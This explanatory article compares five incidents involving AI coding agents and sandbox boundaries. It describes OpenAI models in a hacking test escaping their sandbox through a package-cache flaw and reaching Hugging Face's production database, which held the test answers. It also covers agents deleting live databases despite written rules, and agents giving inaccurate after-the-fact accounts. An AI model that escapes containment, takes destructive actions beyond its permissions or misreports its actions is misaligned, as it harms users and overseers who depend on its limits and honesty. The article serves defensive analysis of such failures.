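In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face while taking a hacking test in OpenAI's own sandbox, with their safety refusals deliberately reduced. They had the privileges of the test environment, which was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package cache, which its maker has since fixed (Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). They then reached Hugging Face's production database, which held the test's answers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving such environments no path to the internet or to production credentials.

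### Which cases needed a sandbox escape

| Case | Authority the code used | Damage | Sandbox escape needed? | Boundary that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchids | The reporter's account on the laptop | None; a demonstration | No | A sandbox limited to the workspace |
| Replit | Full access to the app's only database | About 2,400 live records, later recovered | No | A separate production database |
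| PocketOS | A token for the whole Railway account | The live database, later recovered; more than 30 hours of disruption | No | A narrower token, or delayed deletion |
| Nx | The account of whoever installed the package | Keys, tokens and private code | No | Installation in a sandbox without secrets |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The test environment's permitted services | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | Yes | A test environment with no route to the internet |

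Only the OpenAI models had to break through a sandbox. The attackers in the Orchids and Nx cases had to defeat other protections, on the project and on the publishing process, but once their code reached a victim's computer, it could act without exploiting anything further.

In the Orchids and Nx incidents, a light sandbox, such as a Landlock or Seatbelt policy that allowed access only to the workspace, would have kept Mohsin's line of code and the Nx script away from the owner's other files. Neither piece of code is known to have contained a kernel exploit, so a microVM wouldn't have been necessary.

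In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, even Firecracker isolation would not have prevented the damage by itself, because the code could reach the database with valid credentials. The useful place to restrict access was the service that received the request.

Both of those agents also had written rules against what they did. Lemkin had written his in capital letters, and Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the services receiving its requests have to enforce the limits. The two cases support his conclusion, though they can't show how often written rules work.

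These are five well-known cases, not a representative sample, so they don't show that four in five incidents happen without a sandbox escape. People notice a missing database within minutes, and its owner has good reason to complain in public. An intruder who escaped from a shared platform's sandbox would try to stay unnoticed, and the platform might prefer not to disclose the escape.

### What the reports leave out

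Incident reports often omit the settings that would explain the failure. Crane describes his model, rules and hosting in detail, but he doesn't say whether Cursor's sandbox was on or whether he had allowed commands to run without approval, so a reader can't tell whether a safeguard failed or was never active. The difference matters because in many of the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had switched off the approval prompts.

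Crane and Lemkin each asked the agent why it had deleted the data. Replit's agent said it had panicked, and Cursor's said it had guessed when it should have checked. Both answers spread widely, but they are weak evidence of the cause. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to an upset user, and it may not match whatever produced the command. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was much easier to check. A complete log of the commands would be far more useful, but neither company has published one.

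Early reports can also stay in circulation after the facts change. Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident database entry dated April 27, records "significant data loss". Tom's Hardware later covered the recovery, but anyone who relies on early entries will overstate the permanent damage.

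The number of victims is often uncertain too, and the Nx post-mortem doesn't give one. At the project's average rate, people and automated systems would install Nx about 140,000 times in four hours, but many projects stay on an older version, and an automated server may hold no personal files. The 1,400 repositories are a better indication of how many thefts succeeded, though one victim could account for several of them.

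Reports also rarely mention the attacks that a sandbox stopped. If the Nx script ran in a container with no keys, it found nothing worth stealing, and the owner may never have known. We therefore can't calculate from incidents alone how much a sandbox reduces the risk.

Quiet thefts are missing for a similar reason. The owner of a bowl shop is unlikely to notice that a package has copied the customer list. According to a Reuters report that Forlini cites, even OpenAI didn't realise that its own models were responsible for the attack until after Hugging Face had disclosed it, three days after it ended.
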